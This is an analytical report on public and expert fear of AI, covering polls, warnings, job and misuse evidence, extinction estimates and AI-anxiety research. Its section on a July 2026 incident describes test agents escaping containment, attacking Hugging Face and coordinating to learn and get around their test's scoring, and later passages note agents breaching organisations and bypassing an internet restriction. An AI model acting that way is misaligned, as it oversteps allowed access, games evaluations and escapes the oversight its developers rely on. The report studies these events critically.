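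Messages about dangers in people's own lives may frighten them more than messages about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that extinction is hard to relate to because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing of their own lives in the story. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work, but their result fits the polls in which more people worry about job losses than about extinction.

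### Five public warnings

Experts have warned about AI since Good and Turing's time, but their warnings became more public and they made stronger demands after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

- **May 2023.** Leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- **October 2025.** A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.
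- **Late July 2026.** Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".
- **Early September 2026.** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.
- **12 September 2026.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

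The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, echoed Coxon's warning and put the chance of such an outcome within a decade at more than 10 per cent. These warnings reached a large audience. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Some of the fear is older than all five statements. In March 2020, three years before the first of them, Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for their first thought about AI, and 13 per cent gave an answer about danger or loss of control. Only about 3 per cent of the whole sample mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world, but they did so unprompted.

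### Did opinion change in 2026?

A national warning reaches everyone at once, so researchers can't compare people who heard it with people who didn't. The next best test is to ask people the same question before and after the warning.

In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 55 per cent of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, as Birnbaum reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*. In September, after the warnings, the figure was 53 per cent, so the large rise came before the summer. It came partly after the superintelligence statement of October 2025, but also during a year of enormous spending on data centres and growing worry about work. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points over the same year.

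In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who called AI's effect on society negative rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March.

Chance alone could have produced either change. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is roughly four to five. If Quinnipiac's September poll was about as large as its March one, the true change could have been anything from a fall of almost seven points to a rise of almost three. For Reuters/Ipsos, it could have been anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. Both polls are consistent with no change or with a real rise of two points. If the warnings led one in twenty of the people who followed the news to turn against AI, the national figure would rise by about 3.5 points, which polls of this size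 cannot reliably detect.

The wording of the poll questions further weakens the test. The experts warned about extinction and loss of control, but Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Reuters/Ipsos asked about effects on society now. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that a warning about extinction mainly affects beliefs about extinction, so a good test would repeat an identically worded question about human survival.

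The best data on change over time come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports on a panel of about 1,300 US adults. Of these, 1,241 answered in both February–March and June–July.

| Item | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) |
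| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |

Between Annenberg's two survey waves, only the answers on data centres clearly changed. Opposition to them grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, and the share of all adults who were strongly opposed rose from 31 to 44 per cent. The other questions Annenberg repeated show little increase in fear. The share expecting a positive impact from AI went from 17 to 18 per cent, and the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about it went from 78 to 76 per cent. People reported using AI somewhat less, with 21 per cent not having used it in the past month, up from 16. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on particular areas,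 such as jobs or privacy, in only one wave, so those answers can't show a trend.

The jump on data centres shows that the panel can detect a large change of opinion. It also shows that people can turn against part of the AI industry without becoming gloomier about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the main reasons for opposing a local data centre were electricity costs, water use and noise, which have little to do with superintelligence.

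Annenberg's second wave ended on 19 July, before the employees' letter and the September warnings, so it can't measure their effect. It does suggest that overall opinion was not already becoming more negative in the months before them. Individual answers did change, though overall opinion was steady. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, whereas identical answers would give 1. Some people must have become more hopeful and others less so, or else people with no firm view gave a slightly different answer the second time.

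Even a sharp rise in September would have been hard to interpret, because news of OpenAI's escaped agents came out over the same summer and the midterm election campaign was under way. A poll taken afterwards combines the effects of all these events. Comparing the 69 per cent who followed the slowdown news with the rest wouldn't isolate the effect of that news, because people who were already worried probably followed it more closely.

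### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and presents them as dangers. Others have since accused AI companies of spreading such fears to attract investors, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Hoes and Gilardi cite the AI critics Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who asked readers in a 2023 article to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

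*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that, for one version of this charge to hold, talk of existential risk would have to increase hype and investment, which would then have to draw attention away from present harms. The paper proposes a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted it and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. The dates fit, since the 2023 statement came about six months after ChatGPT, but later warnings could still have helped to raise more money. The paper also cites agreements at OpenAI that restricted discussion of all harms. A company that wanted to advertise through fear would have had less reason to restrict discussion of the most frightening harms.

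The industry's political spending also weighs against the charge. Birnbaum reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Frightened voters tend to want strict rules, so scaring them would undermine that effort. A narrower version of the charge is still plausible, which is that executives use talk of danger to impress investors while resisting binding rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms.

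If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they are not working well. In September, 74 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Investors may react differently to the warnings.

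A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker loses something by giving it. Coxon gave up his job and, according to an NDTV report, left before his shares in the company were fully his. His resignation is hard to explain as marketing for Anthropic or as a way to get rich, though resigning publicly can bring attention and new offers. Hubinger kept his job, so he lost less by giving his warning, and an employer that tolerates such statements may gain a reputation for honesty.

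Amodei's essay is harder to judge because he runs Anthropic, which sells the technology. Most of what he asked for would apply to the whole industry, and slowing down together would hurt each company much less than stopping alone. It could even protect the companies that are ahead. But Anthropic also committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which exposes it to criticism it could have avoided.

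People's motives for warning about AI do not show how dangerous it is, since sincere people can be wrong and a warning that suits a company can still be true. But motives matter when deciding how much weight to give a warning from someone whose evidence is secret. The advertising theory can be tested in one way by watching how companies respond when their warnings lose them customers or lead to binding rules. If they warn mainly to attract money, they should stop at that point.

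## How well founded is the fear?

People fear that AI may take jobs, help people do harm, escape human control or end humanity, and these claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can look for lost jobs in employment records, and for misuse and escapes in reports of real incidents. They have found some evidence for all three, though the effect on jobs looks small so far. No such records exist for human extinction, so that claim rests on arguments and on the opinions of experts, who disagree widely.

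### Jobs

The clearest sign of lost work is among beginners. In August 2026 a study by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 19 per cent employment gap between workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI and their peers, though the study's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

Both findings can be true because young workers in exposed occupations are a small group. If, for example, they make up 2 per cent of all workers, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.4 per cent, which is easy to miss among the economy's usual ups and downs. Firms could also cause the shortfall without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners.

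AI may not be the only cause. Many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt beginners in some of the same occupations. In the first version of their study, from 2025, the Stanford economists compared workers within the same firms to rule out such causes, and still found a gap. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents became common, and an average over all workers can hide losses among the youngest.

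Experts are also less pessimistic about jobs than the public. In Pew Research Center's paired survey of 2025, 64 per cent of US adults and 39 per cent of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes a panel whose median expert predicted that white-collar employment would grow by 2 per cent by 2030, while some industry leaders predicted overall unemployment of at least 10 to 20 per cent. Employment records so far look more like the experts' forecast, but they don't show what will happen if AI becomes able to do whole jobs without supervision, which is what many people are worried about.

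### Misuse

People already try to use AI to do serious harm. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Anthropic and Google have both revealed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. These attempts may not have succeeded, and the companies may have missed others.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds in late 2025. They rated each risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning, and could then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts considered 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed cost-effective safeguards, five risks still exceeded 10 per cent, including weapons and cyberattacks.

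This sounds worse than it is because the study defines "catastrophe" broadly, as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina alone did that much financial damage. A 10 per cent chance of a very expensive cyberattack is a good reason for better security, but it is much less serious than a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths. Experts also rated the likelihood only of risks in their own field, and people who specialise in a danger may well rate it higher than others would.

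All the experts then chose the three risks that worried them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5 per cent chose the centralisation of power, which came second. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 per cent. The experts therefore agreed a little on what to fear most, though fewer than a third chose even the most common risk.

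### The July attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about control of AI comes from an accident. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

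OpenAI invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to get around it.

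The attack shows that a leading AI company can fail to contain its agents and fail to notice for a week. The agents also worked together on something nobody had asked them to do. If loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system, this was only a partial case, because OpenAI could act once it knew. But OpenAI had no control over the attack during the week before it noticed, because people can only stop a system if they know what it is doing.

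It is much weaker evidence about intent. The agents behaved rather like students who break into a school office to see the marking scheme, which they could do without hating their teachers or wanting to run the school. Bostrom's theory of instrumental convergence predicts something similar, since an agent with almost any goal may find it useful to get round a barrier. METR had to infer the agents' aims from what they did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what caused its behaviour. Agents that share a model also tend to behave alike, and these 700 could read each other's messages, so their behaviour should not be counted as 700 independent decisions to attack.

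The attack does not show superintelligence either, since human criminals break into companies too, and the agents were already working on a hacking test. But it also makes the fear of misuse more credible, because agents that can break into a company without being told to could presumably do so for a criminal.

Other incidents followed the same pattern. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI stopped the run. Nobody outside the companies knows how many agent tasks went as intended, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents.

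Specialists disagree about how near the danger is. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger calls the risk from present models low, although he fears for the next decade (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

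### What AI researchers think about extinction

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the newest results, which were collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives the main figures.

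| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the results | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that every occupation can be automated | 2116 | 2098 |

The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers. If five people answered 0, 2, 5, 10 and 64 per cent, for example, the median would be 5 per cent and the mean 16.2. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 per cent of researchers' actual answers in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 per cent. "Researchers think the risk is 5 per cent" therefore describes the midpoint of widely differing answers.

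The median doubled between the two surveys, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. The mean rose by only about two points. In 2024, across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If 2 per cent of them had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have been below 10 again.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 survey that reported a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question's wording let respondents give that answer even if they expected humans to survive under the permanent rule of machines or of a few people who own them. We therefore can't tell from the survey how much of the 5 per cent, or of the newer 10 per cent, refers to everyone dying.

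Most of the invited researchers did not answer. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the result was not produced by researchers who were already very worried about AI.

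Some bias is still possible. Women were only about two-thirds as likely as average to take part, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they were more worried, so their underrepresentation would make the published risk too low. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers. AI Impacts is also defending its own work, mostly with checks on the 2023 survey, which had the higher response rate.

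### What a probability of extinction means

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. If a weather service gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 100 different days and it rains on about ten of them, its forecasts were well calibrated. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. If humanity survives the next ten years, that won't refute a 10 per cent estimate of extinction in that time, since the same estimate gave survival a 90 per cent chance.

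A stated probability of extinction is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how seriously a person takes the possibility, given everything they know and assume. Bets, which philosophers often use to explain degrees of belief, can't explain this one because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end.

Individual estimates are also hard to compare because people have different periods and conditions in mind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates that researchers gave after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. NDTV and SMARTmania report two others.

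| Person | Estimate | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Next decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10% | Potentially within a decade | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None stated | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
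| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reported) | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Williams might give a much lower figure if he included the chance that governments act. These people spoke up during a wave of warnings, so they are not a representative sample of their profession. The producers of the interviews with Irving and Nanda say their selection of interviewees is unrepresentative.

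Practised forecasters tend to see less danger from AI than specialists in the field do. Kauk notes that in one forecasting tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave estimates of the danger that differed about tenfold. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to an event without precedent, and skill at building AI doesn't either. Sarma and colleagues point out that few AI forecasts have known outcomes against which to check anyone's judgement.

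In 2025 the median expert on the panel that Wladawsky-Berger describes gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 seems to have resolved that forecast early. This doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated, since one in five events given a 20 per cent chance should happen. It is a reason to doubt that experts always exaggerate AI's capabilities, but it isn't evidence about whether they exaggerate the harm AI will do to people.

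Agreement on a number doesn't make it more accurate if everyone has the same source. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. But the models learned from human writing, possibly including the surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasts. Human researchers read each other's work too, so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent estimates would.

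### Are experts calmer than the public?

Experts are much more hopeful than the public about AI in general. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts and 17 per cent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Pew's experts had presented or written for AI conferences. Many of them therefore make their living from AI and have a reason to think well of it.

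People who are hopeful about AI often also fear that it could cause extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of researchers in the 2023 survey thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If a poll's only question were whether AI will be good or bad, these researchers would all appear unworried.

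More of the public than of researchers are nearly sure of disaster. In Politico's September 2026 poll in six Western countries, an average of 12 per cent of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. In 2023, only about one researcher in twenty put the risk at 70 per cent or more, though that question also covered disempowerment. The gap may be partly due to wording, because people use "almost certain" more loosely than a number.

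Both groups worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting against human wishes. In the 2024 survey of researchers, 83 per cent saw the spread of false information, such as faked videos, as a substantial or extreme concern for the next 30 years, and 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because researchers, like voters, can take extinction seriously without ranking it first.

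Most of this expert evidence predates the incidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a newer poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect to be good. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about ten points, even if the sample was fair.

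### Is this another technology panic?

People have panicked about new technology before. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how parents, politicians and researchers worried in turn about what radio, television, video games and social media would do to children. In the 1940s, they feared that children were addicted to radio crime dramas. Each time, politicians asked scientists for answers, the scientists started almost from scratch, and a newer technology took over the public's attention before the scientists had good evidence. On this view, we should expect widespread alarm about AI whether or not AI is dangerous.

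That is a good reason not to treat public fear as evidence of danger, but it can't show that there is no danger. People usually call a fear a panic only after it turns out to be exaggerated, so a list of past panics leaves out the warnings that were right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Orben complains that good research comes too late, which is a problem whether or not the technology turns out to be harmful. And some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who develop it, whereas the people alarmed by radio were mostly not the engineers who built it.

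A second doubt is whether AI is as capable as its test scores suggest. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years, and that test material has leaked into training data. Models also do worse on open-ended research than on tasks with a clear finish. This matters for the fear of a takeover, because taking control of the world would be an extremely open-ended task.

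But some harms need only a narrow ability. The agents that attacked the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, did not have to be good at managing a project or running an office. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher recalls that his colleagues avoided speculation because earlier generations had lost their reputation by promising too much. He says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. The gap between tests and real work is therefore a better reason to think human-like AI will take longer than to think it is impossible.

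### Is there a path to extinction?

The sceptics' best argument is that nobody has shown how AI would kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from extinction. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt if today's institutions were gone. An AI that devastated those institutions would still need a way to kill every survivor.

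The distinction can be written as a short formula. Let $F$ be a particular disaster caused by AI, and let $Q$ be the probability that humanity survives if it happens:

$$P(\text{extinction through } F) = P(F) \times (1 - Q)$$

Suppose two people agree that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. One thinks humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving it, which puts the chance of extinction at 0.5 per cent. The other puts survival at 50 per cent, which makes the chance of extinction 5 per cent. Their estimates of extinction differ tenfold only because they disagree about the chance of survival, and neither has any data on that.

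Those who fear extinction reply that the lack of a known plan is little comfort. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and people may be unable to foresee how a superintelligence would defeat them. They add that waiting for a demonstration would be absurd, and that AI could permanently disempower humanity without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* itself accepts that extinction could happen without a collapse first.

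The chess comparison assumes that someone will build a superintelligence, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that it will get enough power over the physical world to act on them. Each of these may happen, but the agents of July 2026 are evidence only that developers can lose track of much weaker systems. That makes it harder to trust a company's promise to keep a superintelligence under control, but the probability of extinction remains as uncertain as the researchers' answers suggest.

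## What does the fear do to the people who feel it?

Fear of AI can affect people's lives whether or not it is well founded. Adults who find AI stressful report somewhat more anxiety and depression than others. Some employees who are anxious about AI put less effort into their jobs, while other people study AI to avoid falling behind. Many people who expect the worst from AI use it anyway. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveying each person once, so it is often unclear whether the fear came first.

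### A questionnaire for AI anxiety

Many researchers measure AI anxiety with the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire that Wang and Wang developed in 2019. People rate 21 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and the ratings add up to a score between 21 and 147. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, lists the scale's four dimensions.

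| Dimension | Statements | What they cover | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning about AI and using it | 56 |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking over people's work | 42 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Risks of AI in society | 28 |
| AI configuration | 3 | Dealing with human-like AI | 21 |

*AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* gives an example statement from each of the first two dimensions. The learning statement is "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious", and the job replacement statement expresses a fear that AI will take somebody's job.

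Researchers describe the other two dimensions inconsistently. Jo uses "sociotechnical blindness" for worries about depending on AI and about AI shutting people out, and "AI configuration" for fear of human-like machines. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, uses the first term for not understanding how AI works and the second for worrying that it will malfunction.

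The scale has little to do with superintelligence, since two-thirds of its statements are about learning and jobs. Someone who is terrified that AI will escape human control but calm about everything else would score 45 in total, even if all four statements on sociotechnical blindness captured her fear (7 on each of those and 1 on each of the other 17). Someone who dreads training in AI and losing her job but never thinks about extinction would score 105. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* measured fear of a machine revolt with three questions separate from those on AI anxiety.

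Versions of the scale also differ. The nursing study had people rate each statement from one to five, so its scores run only from 21 to 105. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* kept only five statements, all about learning or jobs. Two studies that report "high AI anxiety" may therefore be measuring different worries.

The emphasis on learning may help explain why Jo reports particularly high AI anxiety among people aged 60 and over and among retirees, even though younger Americans worry more about AI than older ones in most polls. Retired people can't lose their jobs to AI, but they may well find it hard to learn how to use it.

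### Distress

Jo's mental health figures come from a study of 217 Romanian adults, which measured AI-related technostress, the strain of dealing with technology. People with more technostress tended to be more anxious, with a standardised coefficient of 0.342. Someone with more technostress than 84 per cent of the group would be expected to be more anxious than roughly 63 per cent of it. Technostress accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in anxiety and just under 10 per cent of the differences in depressive symptoms.

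These links are modest, and they don't show that AI made anyone ill, because an anxious person may find any new software stressful. The study also used a general measure of technostress instead of a scale for AI anxiety, so it can't show whether fearing a loss of control over AI is linked to distress in the same way as struggling with a new program at work.

### Withdrawing or catching up

Anxiety about AI sometimes goes with withdrawal at work. For *Assessing the Effect of Artificial Intelligence Anxiety on Turnover Intention*, Uygungil-Erdogan, Şahin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 457 employees of small and medium-sized firms in the Turkish province of Kırıkkale. They found little or no direct link between AI anxiety and wanting to leave, but they did find an indirect one. Anxious employees were more likely to "quiet quit", or stay in their job but do only what it required, and employees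 who did this were more likely to want to leave.

Causation could also run the other way. An employee who has already decided to leave may stop making an effort, and may then be quicker to notice signs that AI is about to make the job worthless. Uygungil-Erdogan and colleagues measured intention to quit rather than actual departures, and many people who think about leaving a job never do.

Other studies link the fear of AI with an effort to adapt. Wu and He (2026) surveyed 350 undergraduates for *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students*. They used protection motivation theory, which holds that people protect themselves when a threat seems serious and likely to affect them, and when they believe they can do something effective about it. They treated learning about AI as this kind of protection.

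Students who saw a greater threat from AI were more anxious and more motivated to improve their AI skills, and motivated students were more willing to keep learning. Anxiety accounted for only a small part of the link between threat and motivation. Wu and He also found several combinations of conditions that went with a strong intention to learn. One was anxiety together with a belief in being able to cope, and another was confidence together with motivation, so students could want to learn without being afraid.

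Yang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement*, found something similar among 387 knowledge workers. Feeling threatened by AI was linked to deeper use of AI agents, such as building them into everyday work, but only indirectly, through confidence in using AI and a wish to avoid being replaced or left behind. The link between feeling threatened and that wish was stronger among people with postgraduate education. The study covers how people use agents after adopting them, so it offers little evidence about anyone who was too frightened to start.

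Conditions other than confidence also seem to matter. Liang and Du (2026), in *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, surveyed 548 humanities and social science students in China. Students saw AI as less of a threat to their prospects if they felt able to cope with the changes it brings, and as more of a threat if they doubted that the effort of learning AI skills would benefit their careers. Of the five background factors in the study, having too much to do had the strongest overall link with feeling threatened. A student with two jobs, for example, may know that an AI course would help but have no time to take it.

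The conditions that lead to withdrawal are less clear. Uygungil-Erdogan and colleagues cite earlier research that connects it with burnout and with too little information and support from employers. That fits the Chinese findings, since employees without time or training have little chance to catch up. But the Turkish and Chinese studies asked different questions of different people, so comparing them can't show that support turns withdrawal into learning.

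The same person may both withdraw and adapt. An accountant who expects her firm to replace her could do the minimum at the office and study AI every evening. She would count as withdrawing in the Turkish study and as adapting in the Chinese studies.

Each of these studies shows only which answers tended to go together at one moment. Wu and He say that their survey cannot establish causes or changes over time. A stronger study would give a randomly chosen half of a group of worried employees time and training to learn AI, then follow both halves for a year to see who learned, who lost interest and who actually left.

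### Using a technology that one fears

In December 2026 Aktuálně.cz, a Czech news site, reported a survey in which the polling agency STEM/MARK asked 512 adults what they expected of AI.

| Expectation | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will escape human control and act against people | 31% |
| AI will stay under human control | 21% |
| People will greatly restrict AI development, or it will stop | 15% |
| AI will escape human control but still benefit humanity | 12% |
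| Nothing will change much | 7% |
| No clear view | 14% |

In all, 43 per cent expected people to lose control of AI, though more than a quarter of that group thought it would turn out well. Among sceptics, 74 per cent used AI, compared with 87 per cent of optimists. Aktuálně.cz does not define "sceptics", who may be just the 31 per cent in the first row or include others. If they are the 31 per cent, each group had only about 160 or 170 people, and the true gap in AI use could be between about 4 and 22 points.

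The fear may explain less of this gap than it seems to. Aktuálně.cz's *Co všechno o nás ví?* describes an October STEM/MARK survey that also had 512 respondents and may be the same one. In it, 397 people, or 78 per cent, used AI. If the surveys are the same, only about 70 per cent of people who were neither sceptics nor optimists used AI, slightly below the figure for sceptics. That would mean optimists are unusually likely to use AI, while sceptics are about as likely to use it as people in neither group.

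Counting users also hides how much each person uses AI, since someone who asks a chatbot for one translation a month and someone who talks to it all day may both count. MAM's *Češi chtějí od AI hlavně jistotu* (2026) covers another STEM/MARK survey, of 506 people in July, in which people with a negative view of AI used it less often and for fewer tasks.

Fear of AI can grow even as more people use it. According to iDNES.cz's *Průzkum odhalil vztah Čechů k AI. Počet uživatelů roste, obavy ale také*, a survey by the research agency NMS found that the share of Czechs who were afraid of AI rose by 19 percentage points in a year, to 31 per cent, while the number of users grew. The share with a purely positive view barely changed, at 44 per cent. Most of the newly fearful seem to have had mixed feelings the year before.

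People can sincerely fear AI and still use it without contradiction. One person's refusal to use a chatbot would hardly affect whether a superintelligence escapes control, but it could add an hour to that person's work every day. People who worry about climate change drive cars for much the same reason. Some AI users may also fear future systems rather than the one on their phone. And people who fear being replaced have a reason to use AI more, as the knowledge workers did. CIOtrends' *Češi umělou inteligenci používají každý den* describes a Czech study that concluded that people accept AI because it is useful, even when they neither trust nor fully understand it.

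Privacy is harder to explain this way because users bear much of the risk themselves. In the survey about the future of AI, 74 per cent of sceptics and 64 per cent of optimists thought AI on a phone could access personal or sensitive information without their knowledge. Yet four in ten AI users in the October survey had told an AI something sensitive, and 34 per cent had discussed their physical or mental health with it. Convenience probably explains some of this, and having no one else to ask may also contribute.

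### When worry becomes a medical problem

Jo describes AI anxiety, which is not a psychiatric diagnosis, as a reaction to stress that can make existing problems worse. Jo divides it into five overlapping kinds: anxiety about keeping up, about losing one's job or role, about systems that people can't understand or control, about the boundary between humans and machines, and about catastrophe. One kind can lead to another. A person who can't master a new program may start to fear for her job, and then for the future of society.

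The questions people bring to psychologists about AI are often personal. The psychologist Elaine Ryan has heard clients and readers ask, "Where do I fit now?", according to Futurism's *AI Anxiety*. *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, notes that most people don't worry about an AI apocalypse day to day.

Jo recommends that clinicians ask four kinds of question:

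- Does the fear have a realistic basis, or is it persistently out of proportion to the threat?
- Does the patient avoid work, information or people because of it?
- Can the patient still consider evidence against the belief, or has it become fixed?
- Has it harmed the patient's sleep, work or relationships, or led to thoughts of suicide?

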